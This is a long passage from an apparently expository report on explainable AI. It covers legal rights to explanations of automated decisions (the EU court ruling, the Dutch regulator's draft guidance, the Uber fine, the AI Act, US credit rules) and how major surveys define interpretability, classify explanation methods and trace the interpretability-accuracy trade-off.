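In CK's case, the court read Article 15 in the light of recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for that person (paragraph 57). In paragraph 58, the court defined this as a right to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that they can contest the decision.

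An organization can't meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The judges relied on guidelines from EU data protection authorities, under which organizations should find simple ways to convey the criteria behind a decision but don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60). People must also be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and the system's complexity does not relieve anyone of the duty to explain it (paragraph 61). The Vienna court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result (paragraph 62).

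So the ruling contradicts the main claim of Wachter and her colleagues, although the judges based the right to an explanation on Article 15 and didn't find one in the text of Article 22. Their reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's, because the judges worked out what people must receive from what they need to contest a decision.

Paragraph 62 describes a counterfactual explanation, an approach Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Such explanations work for a black box too, because the lender doesn't need to understand the model. The invented lender could lower the debt entered on the application form, rerun its neural network and report truthfully that the applicant would have got the loan if the debt had not been high. But with forty fields, many changes might reverse the refusal, and the judges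 gave no guidance on which ones the lender should report.

An interpretable model doesn't automatically satisfy the court either. A lender could probably put the four-cell table in a letter unchanged. The pneumonia model, with its 56 plotted terms, is interpretable to doctors and data scientists, but a lender that sent an applicant 56 similar charts would probably fail the test in paragraph 59.

The words "actually applied" may be the hardest requirement for users of black boxes to meet, because many post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. A later section examines how closely they match it. In CK's case, the judges said that if the real assessment differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the real one.

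The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a company's secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. A judge can therefore check a secret formula for the person even if the person can't see it. Neither American court went this far for Eric Loomis or Houston's teachers.

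*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, notes that the judgment also binds other national courts, while CK's dispute returns to the court in Vienna. According to PPC Land, in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, four months before SCHUFA introduced its simpler score.

### What the Dutch regulator would accept

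The judgment left regulators to work out what an adequate explanation looks like in practice. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance in April 2026. The draft requires two explanations, according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Everyone should get a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. Anyone who asks should also get a personal explanation of which of their data counted, how much each factor weighed in their case, what intermediate scores or categories the system assigned them, and how all this led to the outcome. The organization normally has a month to reply.

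The regulator recommends plain wording and a short overview, with more detail a click away. According to PPC Land, the regulator's example of what to avoid is telling an applicant that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version tells them that the lender rejected the application and that the size of the loan they asked for mattered most.

The draft also cites a Finnish case that shows how much a counterfactual can reveal. An automated system rejected a man's loan application. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A list of the most important factors might have included sex and language without making clear that they decided the case.

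The regulator places models on a scale from easily understood to opaque. Small decision trees, short sets of rules and simple formulas are at the easy end. One such formula prices a house at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. Larger models are in the middle if organizations can make them partly transparent with additional techniques, such as calculating how much each input contributed to a result or finding counterfactuals. The regulator cites a study that found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organizations may have to add more information.

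The regulator sees no technique that adequately explains the most opaque models. An organization that wants to use one for automated decisions would have to establish beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain. Asking a large language model for its own reasons wouldn't count as an explanation, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. If it answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without explaining how it produced it.

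In practice, this would make it very hard for a lender to let a language model refuse loans without human involvement. The draft seems stricter here than the Court of Justice, which would let a national court accept a counterfactual. A lender can produce counterfactuals for a language model by changing the application and running the model again. But they may be unreliable if the answer also changes when the wording is slightly different or the same application is run twice.

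The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, then listed the responses as being processed. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, its description of a workshop that month, that it planned to publish the guidance later in the year. There seems to be no final version yet, so organizations have only a draft from one national regulator to guide them.

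### Uber's two breaches

In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over events between 2018 and 2022. The case started when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organization, and it moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The regulator found two breaches, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

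The first was a breach of Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions. The regulator found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customers rated the drivers too low, and deactivated the accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. CNIL, the French regulator, also worked on the case, and its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the breach to a complete lack of human intervention.

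A better explanation or a more interpretable model wouldn't have fixed this breach. Suppose a company deactivates every driver whose average rating falls below a published number. Any driver can understand that rule, but if no human is involved, the decisions are still solely automated and have serious effects, so the company needs one of the three exceptions and the safeguards that go with it.

Uber also breached Article 13, because it hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions. It could have avoided this breach by informing them properly, without changing its software.

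The fine covers both breaches, and PPC Land reports that the published summary does not divide it between them. A 2023 fine against Uber for failing to inform drivers was only 10 million euros, which suggests that most of the new fine is for the automated decisions. But the comparison is rough, since fines also depend on a company's turnover and how serious each breach was.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected (126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021). The regulator says Uber has since stopped the violations.

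In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. Organizations could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text.

Britain has already loosened its version of the EU rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organization base automated decisions on its own legitimate interests, which the EU does not allow, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. The organization must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the outcome before a human. The law firm doubts that the new rules would have made Uber's process legal.

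### The EU AI Act

The right that CK won has a large gap, because it may not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter looks at a system's ranking of applicants and then genuinely makes the choice, a rejected applicant may have no right to know how the ranking worked. Article 15 requires the information "at least" for decisions made without such involvement, which leaves room for a wider reading.

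Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, including systems for hiring and credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who is seriously affected by such a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A recruiter could perhaps comply by saying that the system's ranking of applicants determined who got an interview and that she then chose among them based on their experience, without explaining how the system calculated the ranking.

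Article 13 of the AI Act protects the organizations that use a high-risk system, and helps the people affected only indirectly. Developers must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring interpretability. The article doesn't specify whether the model itself must be readable or whether a post-hoc explanation is enough.

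These rules also support human oversight. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary on the Uber case, says the responsible person must be able to understand and critically assess the system's output, and to override it where appropriate. A recruiter who sees only a number has little basis for overriding it.

In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 13 will apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

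Article 86's start date is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter, on enforcement and remedies, that was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and delaying the duties on high-risk systems doesn't obviously delay a right that individuals hold. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so anyone who invokes it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether that category has legal effect yet.

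### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, requires a statement of specific reasons. The lender can include the statement with the refusal or tell applicants that they may request it. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders must give the principal reasons and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

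The reasons can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four is unlikely to help, and a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender could therefore cite only "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment" when refusing someone, since both appear on the official sample form. The applicant wouldn't learn that either problem alone would have been acceptable, whereas a European applicant who received a counterfactual explanation would.

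A lender that uses a points score can find the principal reasons with simple arithmetic. One method in the commentary is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and to report the factors where the applicant falls furthest short. A tree ensemble or a neural network has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method to estimate how much each input contributed.

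In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest item on the sample form if the real reason isn't listed.

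Both circulars were only guidance. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a broad retreat from issuing them, so the circulars may no longer represent its view. But withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the act or Regulation B. A lender that reports the wrong reasons because nobody can tell what its model did would still have trouble showing that it had given the principal reasons.

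These duties cover credit, and some states are adding their own for jobs and housing. In 2025, California's privacy regulator completed rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as employment, housing, education and health care. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people before using it and, on request, explain its logic and how it led to that person's outcome. Unlike European companies, they can leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator or a court. California's rules will probably matter less for loans than for jobs, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial-privacy rules.

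Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. If an AI system contributed to an adverse decision about, for example, someone's job, loan or housing, the organization would have had to state the principal reasons for the decision and how much the system contributed to it. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, and a later law, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027.

### Which rules affect the choice of model

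None of these laws expressly requires an organization to use an interpretable model. They differ in what the affected person receives and in how hard they make it to use a black box:

| Rule | What the affected person receives | Effect on black boxes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice and general information about the logic | Small |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of their own result, on request | The organization must be able to give a true and simple account |
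| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from most solely automated decisions | None in particular, since simple models count too |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Nothing directly | Users must be able to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably small |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for a refusal | The lender must be able to identify the real reasons |
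| California's rules | Notice, then the logic and the outcome on request | Moderate, with an exemption for trade secrets |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Information, and human review if they contest the decision | Small |

The Dutch draft comes closest to a requirement for interpretable models, since the regulator doubts that anyone can adequately explain the most opaque ones. In both the draft and the bureau's 2022 circular, the objection to a black box is that its owner can't find out the true reasons for a decision, so a sufficiently faithful post-hoc method would remove the objection.

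Only a few of the rules would have helped with the pneumonia model. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient it had sent home that asthma had lowered their risk score, and the patient might see nothing wrong with that. Of the rules in the table, Article 13 of the AI Act is the most likely to help hospital staff find the asthma error. It won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

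## How do the major surveys define and classify explainable AI?

Explainable AI has no agreed definition. The best-known surveys differ even on whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing, which is a problem when laws require both explanations of decisions and systems whose output users can interpret. The surveys agree more on how to classify methods. They group them by whether people can read the model itself, how much of the model an explanation covers, which models a method works on, and what form the explanation takes.

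### Five attempts at a definition

Much of the vocabulary comes from five works that appeared between 2016 and 2019. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examined what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. The others are *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) and works by Doshi-Velez and Kim, Adadi and Berrada, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

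| Work | Key words |
|---|---|
| Lipton | Interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and "holds no agreed upon meaning" |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" |
| Guidotti and colleagues | An explanation is "an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans" |
| Adadi and Berrada | A black box "cannot be directly explained"; XAI holds promise for "improving trust and transparency" |
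| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | An explainable AI "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand" |

Lipton noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and after reviewing the literature he concluded that researchers were using it for several different ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim took their definition from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. In 2020, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, still listed the lack of a rigorous, accepted definition among the field's challenges, even though it traced the field's roots back more than 200 years to regression modelling.

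Guidotti and colleagues define interpretability almost exactly as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, but they also require an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the decision maker, so it must match what the decision maker does as well as make sense to people. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat the phrase "accurate proxy" when they list the field's terminology, but their own definition only requires that the model's functioning become clear or easy to understand.

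This omission matters because a clear explanation can be false. Suppose the invented lender's network refuses someone because of high debt and a short job history, but the lender writes that the reason was a missed phone bill. The letter is clear, so it arguably satisfies Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' wording, though they surely didn't intend that. It fails Guidotti and colleagues' condition. Lipton warns that people who design explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares these to officials attributing college admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership", which often disguises discrimination. The Court of Justice's demand for the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data is also closer to Guidotti and colleagues' definition.

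### Synonyms or opposites

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain. Under this definition, "interpretable" and "explainable" mean much the same. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats them that way in an introductory brief, noting that people often refer to interpretability as explainability.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call this a misuse. They describe interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. By these definitions, the lender's four-cell table is interpretable, while its neural network could at best be explainable. But they don't keep to this distinction. On the next page, they define interpretability as the ability to explain something in understandable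 terms, which sounds active.

Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs (2022), in *Interpretability versus Explainability*, instead use the two terms for two research fields, neither of which contains the other. Researchers in interpretable machine learning build "glass-box" models that people can read, while those in explainable AI try to understand black boxes. Zerilli (2022), in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, defines interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems.

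Calling the lender's model "interpretable" can therefore mean that people can read the model, that someone can explain its outputs, or that the explanations make sense to the people who receive them. People can't read the lender's network, but a good enough post-hoc method might make it interpretable in the other two senses.

The ambiguity also affects the claim that making a model more interpretable generally makes it less accurate. Lipton points out that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't reduce its predictive performance, because the model itself doesn't change. So the claim can only be about models that people can read. Someone who uses "interpretable" both for these models and for opaque models explained afterwards can easily overlook this.

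Rudin, who argues for readable models, wrote with several co-authors in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish between explaining a black box and designing an interpretable model. Even Rudin and her co-authors say they find the literature hard to follow. "Universally" seems too harsh, since Lipton, Guidotti and colleagues, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues all separate the two when they classify methods. The complaint is fairer when applied to terminology, because a paper with "explainability" in its title may be about readable models.

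### Clear to whom?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also started from a dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They found this incomplete because both the choice of details and the clarity of the result depend on the audience. Their own definition therefore begins "Given an audience".

They use logistic regression as an example. A statistician can read such a model directly, but people without statistical training may need charts or other help, so the same model can count as transparent or as needing a post-hoc explanation. They also cite a study in which the format of the numbers made a difference. People estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities, and in 46 percent when given natural frequencies. For the lender, this would mean writing "50 out of 100 applicants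 like you fail to repay" instead of "your risk is 0.50".

But nobody can measure interpretability in this sense by examining the model alone. Anyone who claims that additive models are interpretable must also specify for whom. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that it is hard to measure objectively whether a person has understood something. They suggest that researchers could at least measure how much an explanation simplifies a model, for instance by counting parameters, although this doesn't work for charts or text.

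Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, handle the audience differently. They judge an interpretation by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, and only relevancy depends on a human audience. This seems better, because an explanation can then be relevant to an applicant and still count as wrong.

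### Four ways to sort methods

The broadest division is between models that people can read and explanations that someone adds later. For Lipton, a transparent model shows how it works, while a post-hoc explanation shows what else people can learn from the model. He adds that the division is "not absolute". Suppose the lender trains a short decision tree to copy its network's outputs. The tree is a post-hoc explanation while the network makes the decisions, but it becomes an interpretable model if the lender replaces the network with it.

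Researchers have tended either to explain black boxes or to favour interpretable predictors and discard explanations completely (Leblanc, 2023). Leblanc sees flaws in both approaches, because interpretable predictors are usually harder to train and still aren't fully transparent, while people have to take explanations of black boxes on trust.

Methods also differ in how much they explain. A global explanation covers the whole model and a local one covers a single decision. Guidotti and colleagues turn the distinction into two formal problems. Call the black box *b*. Model explanation means finding a readable predictor *c* that imitates *b* everywhere, whereas in outcome explanation *c* only has to account for one case. They judge *c* by its accuracy and its fidelity, and in the simplest version both are shares of matching answers:

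$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_{[c(x_i) = y_i]} \qquad \text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_{[c(x_i) = b(x_i)]}$$

*x* stands for a case's inputs and *y* for the actual outcome. Accuracy compares *c* with *y*, and fidelity compares *c* with the black box's output. Suppose someone sums up the lender's network as "refuse everyone with high debt". Among the 1,000 test applicants, the network refuses the 100 who have both problems, while the summary would refuse 250. The two agree on 850 applicants, so the fidelity is 85 percent. If a refusal counts as a prediction of default, the summary is 74 percent accurate and the network is 83 percent accurate.

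The summary and the network disagree only about the 150 people with high debt and a longer job history. The summary matches the network for everyone it refused, so a lender that checked the summary only against its refusal letters would find nothing wrong.

Guidotti and colleagues add two more problems. Black box inspection aims to show how the model behaves, for example by charting how the output changes as one input varies, without using a stand-in predictor. In transparent box design, the developer trains a readable model from the start, as the lender did with its table.

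Another distinction is whether a method works on any model or only on one type. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A model-specific method relies on the model's structure, for example by tracing signals back through the layers of a neural network. Some model-specific methods are still fairly general. For example, a method that calculates how fast the output changes with each input needs access to a network's weights, but it works on most neural networks. It doesn't work on an ordinary tree ensemble, because the ensemble's output changes in jumps.

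Even a model-agnostic method usually has to run the model many times. Guidotti and colleagues mention the questions of whether people can query the black box at will and whether they know all of its inputs, but leave both aside because they found too little research on them. The surveys therefore help much more with models that are too complex to understand than with models that are kept secret. Eric Loomis had only one report with three COMPAS scores, so he could not have used a method that needs thousands of trial runs.

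Explanations come in different forms, such as rules, charts, scores or sentences. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* sorts methods mainly by form, with an extra class for "mixed explanations". Guidotti and colleagues also record the type of data. They consider tables the easiest format for people to understand. Algorithms must first convert images and texts into lists of numbers that people can't read, so a decision tree trained on those lists wouldn't be readable either.

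### Three levels of transparency

Models that people can read are not all readable in the same way. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
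- Algorithmic transparency applies to training. For instance, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet.

The lender's table has all three. Anyone can look up a risk, both inputs have an obvious meaning, and the lender can train the table just by counting the defaults in each cell. The pneumonia model with 56 terms is decomposable, because doctors can look at each plotted term separately, but few people could work through all of them for one patient. A large neural network has none of the three, and Lipton remarks that the same is true of human beings.

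Decomposability can give people false confidence. In one of Lipton's examples, a linear model predicts who will catch flu by giving each input a fixed weight. The weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Presumably vulnerable people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. The meaning of each weight changes when a developer adds or removes another input, even though it appears plain.

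Lipton doesn't rank the levels, and he thinks developers often have to choose between them. Mathematicians understand how linear models train, but to compete with deep networks, they often need heavily processed inputs that may mean little to a reader. Deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognize, but nobody can guarantee that their training will succeed on a new problem. So he rejects the popular claim that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He also denies that any family of models is interpretable by nature, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

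Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopt the three levels but nest them, so every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This puts all readable models on one scale, and a model moves down the scale as it grows. A small decision tree is simulatable. A larger tree is only decomposable, because people can understand its parts but can't follow it as a whole. If the tree grows further and its conditions combine inputs in complicated ways, people need mathematical tools to analyse it, and it is only algorithmically transparent.

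Under Lipton's definitions, the nesting fails. If the lender relabels the two inputs of its table "FEAT_1" and "FEAT_2", anyone can still look up the right risk, so the table is simulatable. But it is no longer decomposable, because the reader can't tell what the inputs mean. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring readable inputs for simulatability too. They also describe algorithmic transparency mainly as understanding how a model gets from its inputs to its output, whereas Lipton means understanding the training algorithm. A tiny tree that a developer found by random search, and might not find again, would be simulatable under both definitions but lack algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense.

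Barredo Arrieta and colleagues then sort whole families of models by whether they need post-hoc explanation. Six families don't, including linear models, decision trees, additive models and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts a case from the most similar past cases. Five do, including tree ensembles and several types of neural network. This classification doesn't fit well with the rest of their survey, which says that non-experts may need charts to understand logistic regression and that a neural network with a single unit is simulatable. Anyone who compares "interpretable" and "black-box" models by family name will count a tree with 200 conditions as interpretable.

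### Measuring interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition ends with "to a human", so an obvious way to measure interpretability is to test people. The experiments they suggest include forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and a new case and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and have to say what would need to change to get a different one. Researchers can run these tests with members of the public. A more expensive test is to check whether explanations help experts in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses.

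The option that requires the fewest resources involves no human participants. Researchers measure a property of the model, such as the depth of a decision tree, and use it as a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the type of model is easier to understand.

Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers generally approximated a model's complexity by its size, for example by counting the non-zero weights in a linear model or the conditions in a rule. Few of the works they reviewed considered the user's expertise, and none reported real experiments on how long people needed to understand an explanation.

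Size is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of model, because nobody knows whether a tree six levels deep is easier to understand than a linear model with ten weights. It can mislead even for a single model. In a list of fifty rules, an applicant who matches the first rule has to read only that one, but an applicant who matches the last has to read all fifty. Guidotti and colleagues mention the average number of conditions checked per case as a more accurate measure for such lists, and by that measure a long list could be simpler than a short one.

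### Six answers to a refused applicant

Lipton describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualizations, local explanations and examples. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add simplification and feature relevance. Suppose the lender's forty-field network refuses an applicant with high debt and a short job history, and that each method correctly recovers the pattern in the four-cell table. The applicant might receive any of these:

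| Kind | What the lender could provide |
|---|---|
| Text | "High debt together with a short job history makes it too likely that you won't repay." |
| Visualization | A chart of the applicant's risk with and without high debt, with a line at the limit of 0.30 |
| Local explanation | For people with a short job history, high debt raises the risk by 0.30 |
| Example | Of 100 earlier applicants with the same two problems, 50 defaulted |
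| Simplification | The four-cell table, as a stand-in for the network |
| Feature relevance | High debt contributed 0.20 to the risk and the short job history contributed 0.20 |

These explanations are all true here, but they leave out different things. The local explanation is correct for this applicant but not for a colleague with a longer job history, for whom high debt adds only 0.10. Lipton gives a more extreme example from image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture where a change would most affect a network's output, but moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

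A text explanation may not describe a model's decisions faithfully, however plausible it appears. In one system that Lipton describes, one model learned to choose actions and another learned to put the first model's strategy into words. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so it learned to sound like a person explaining a move.

A developer can find examples by recording how strongly each of the network's internal units responds to the applicant's data, then looking for past cases that produced similar responses. Doctors similarly use case studies to support a treatment plan. But the applicant may not see the similarity between those cases and her own, and a lender could not reasonably send her other people's files.

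The feature relevance scores are easy to misread because they split the extra 0.20 for having both problems equally between the two. An applicant who takes her scores literally would expect her risk to fall from 0.50 to 0.30 if she cleared her debt. Her risk would actually fall to 0.20, because clearing the debt would remove all of the extra 0.20. If the lender's limit were 0.25, she would wrongly conclude that clearing the debt was not enough.

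A counterfactual explanation gives her the right number, a risk of 0.20 without the high debt, at which the lender grants the loan. This is probably the answer an applicant would most like, and it resembles what the Court of Justice said might be enough in CK's case. But it isn't one of the six kinds. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss a similar technique, which tests what changes in the inputs would alter the output, but they classify it under feature relevance.

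### One method, several categories

The categories also overlap. LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, builds a simple linear model around a single prediction. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify it as both simplification and local explanation, while Lipton discusses it only as a local explanation.

The six kinds overlap because they describe different aspects of an explanation. "Local" describes how much of the model the explanation covers, "simplification" describes how it was produced, and "text" and "visualization" describe its form. If the lender fits a small linear model around one refusal and draws a bar chart of its weights, the result is local, a simplification, a visualization and arguably a set of relevance scores.

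Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys on explainable AI and merged their classifications. They found that the existing schemes overlapped considerably. Most were shallow, covered only part of the field, or served mainly to divide a survey into chapters. The need to organize chapters may explain some of these weaknesses, since a survey's author has to place each method in one chapter even if it fits several. Five works were more detailed, but each included aspects that the others lacked.

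Schwalbe and Finzel's own scheme is a list of traits, and a method can have many of them at once. They separate what needs explaining from the component that explains it, and they include ways of evaluating explanations. They classified more than 50 example methods to show that the scheme works in practice. It is meant for people with a particular problem. For instance, a bank that buys its model from a supplier could immediately rule out every method that needs access to the model's internals. Schwalbe and Finzel argue that access to internals and the local-global distinction cover only a small part of what matters in practice. They call their taxonomy complete with respect to the literature they found.

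"Comprehensibility" still has at least three meanings, even after the schemes were merged. Guidotti and colleagues use it as another name for interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form people understand. Schwalbe and Finzel reserve it for systems that people can also interact with, by exploring the reasons for a decision step by step or by correcting the system. Their definition of interpretability is also stricter than most, because it requires people to understand the model's purpose as well as its decisions.

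In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) classify explainable AI by purpose and attribute the field's slow progress partly to incompatible goals. They distinguish BLUE XAI, which serves people and their values, from RED XAI, which serves to validate models and which they consider under-explored. The lender's letter to an applicant would be BLUE and the search for errors like the asthma rule would be RED, though the same method could serve either purpose.

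### Language models

The older surveys were mostly written for predictors like the lender's, which take a set of known inputs and give one of a few possible outputs. Their definitions are harder to apply to language models. Guidotti and colleagues measure fidelity by how often two predictors give the same label, but a language model produces free text, and two refusals of the same loan can be worded differently. It is also unclear what counts as one decision, because the model generates a refusal letter piece by piece, and the applicant gains nothing from learning why it produced the word "regret".

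In Lipton's examples of text explanations, a separate model supplies the words, but a language model can write its own explanation, either after its answer or as working before it. This is hard to place in the usual scheme because there is no separate explanation method, yet nobody can read the decision off the model's weights. Lipton points out that people's processes for making decisions may be distinct from their processes for explaining them. The Dutch regulator raises a similar doubt about language models when it distinguishes justifying an answer from explaining how the model produced it.

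More recent work has started to consider these systems. Longo and colleagues (2024) included generative AI in a road map for XAI research. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want researchers to use interpretability alongside benchmark scores to evaluate models, and are less concerned with explaining decisions to the people affected. Interpretability could help find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms that invalidate a model's outputs, and predict problems.

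Lee and colleagues argue that for this to work, claims about a model's inner workings must meet scientific standards by being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The lender's explanations could meet the same standards. If the lender says it refused someone because of her high debt, it should be able to remove the debt from her application, run the model again and see the refusal disappear. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition doesn't require such a test.

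## Where does the trade-off claim come from, and has it been measured?

The trade-off claim holds that making a model more interpretable generally makes it less accurate. It is older than XAI as a named field, and its best-known source is a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, who supported it with error rates. In 2016 DARPA drew the claim as a chart without data, and later surveys printed similar charts. Testing the claim properly means measuring both how accurate different models are and how well people understand them, and understanding is much harder to measure than accuracy.

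### Breiman's trees and forests

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced their data and seldom checked how well it predicted. He preferred to treat nature as a black box and judge models by their predictions for new cases. But he saw a drawback, because "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

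He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His evidence for the trees' A+ was an anecdote. In the late 1970s he had studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained a large tree to a group of judges. One question in the tree was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood the question, but the tree showed only that cases took longer in District N, not who was at fault.

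Breiman measured predictive accuracy by comparing single trees with random forests on ten data sets. On the five smaller ones, he held back a random tenth of the cases, trained both models on the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The other five came with their own test cases.

| Data set | Single tree, % wrong | Random forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
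| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

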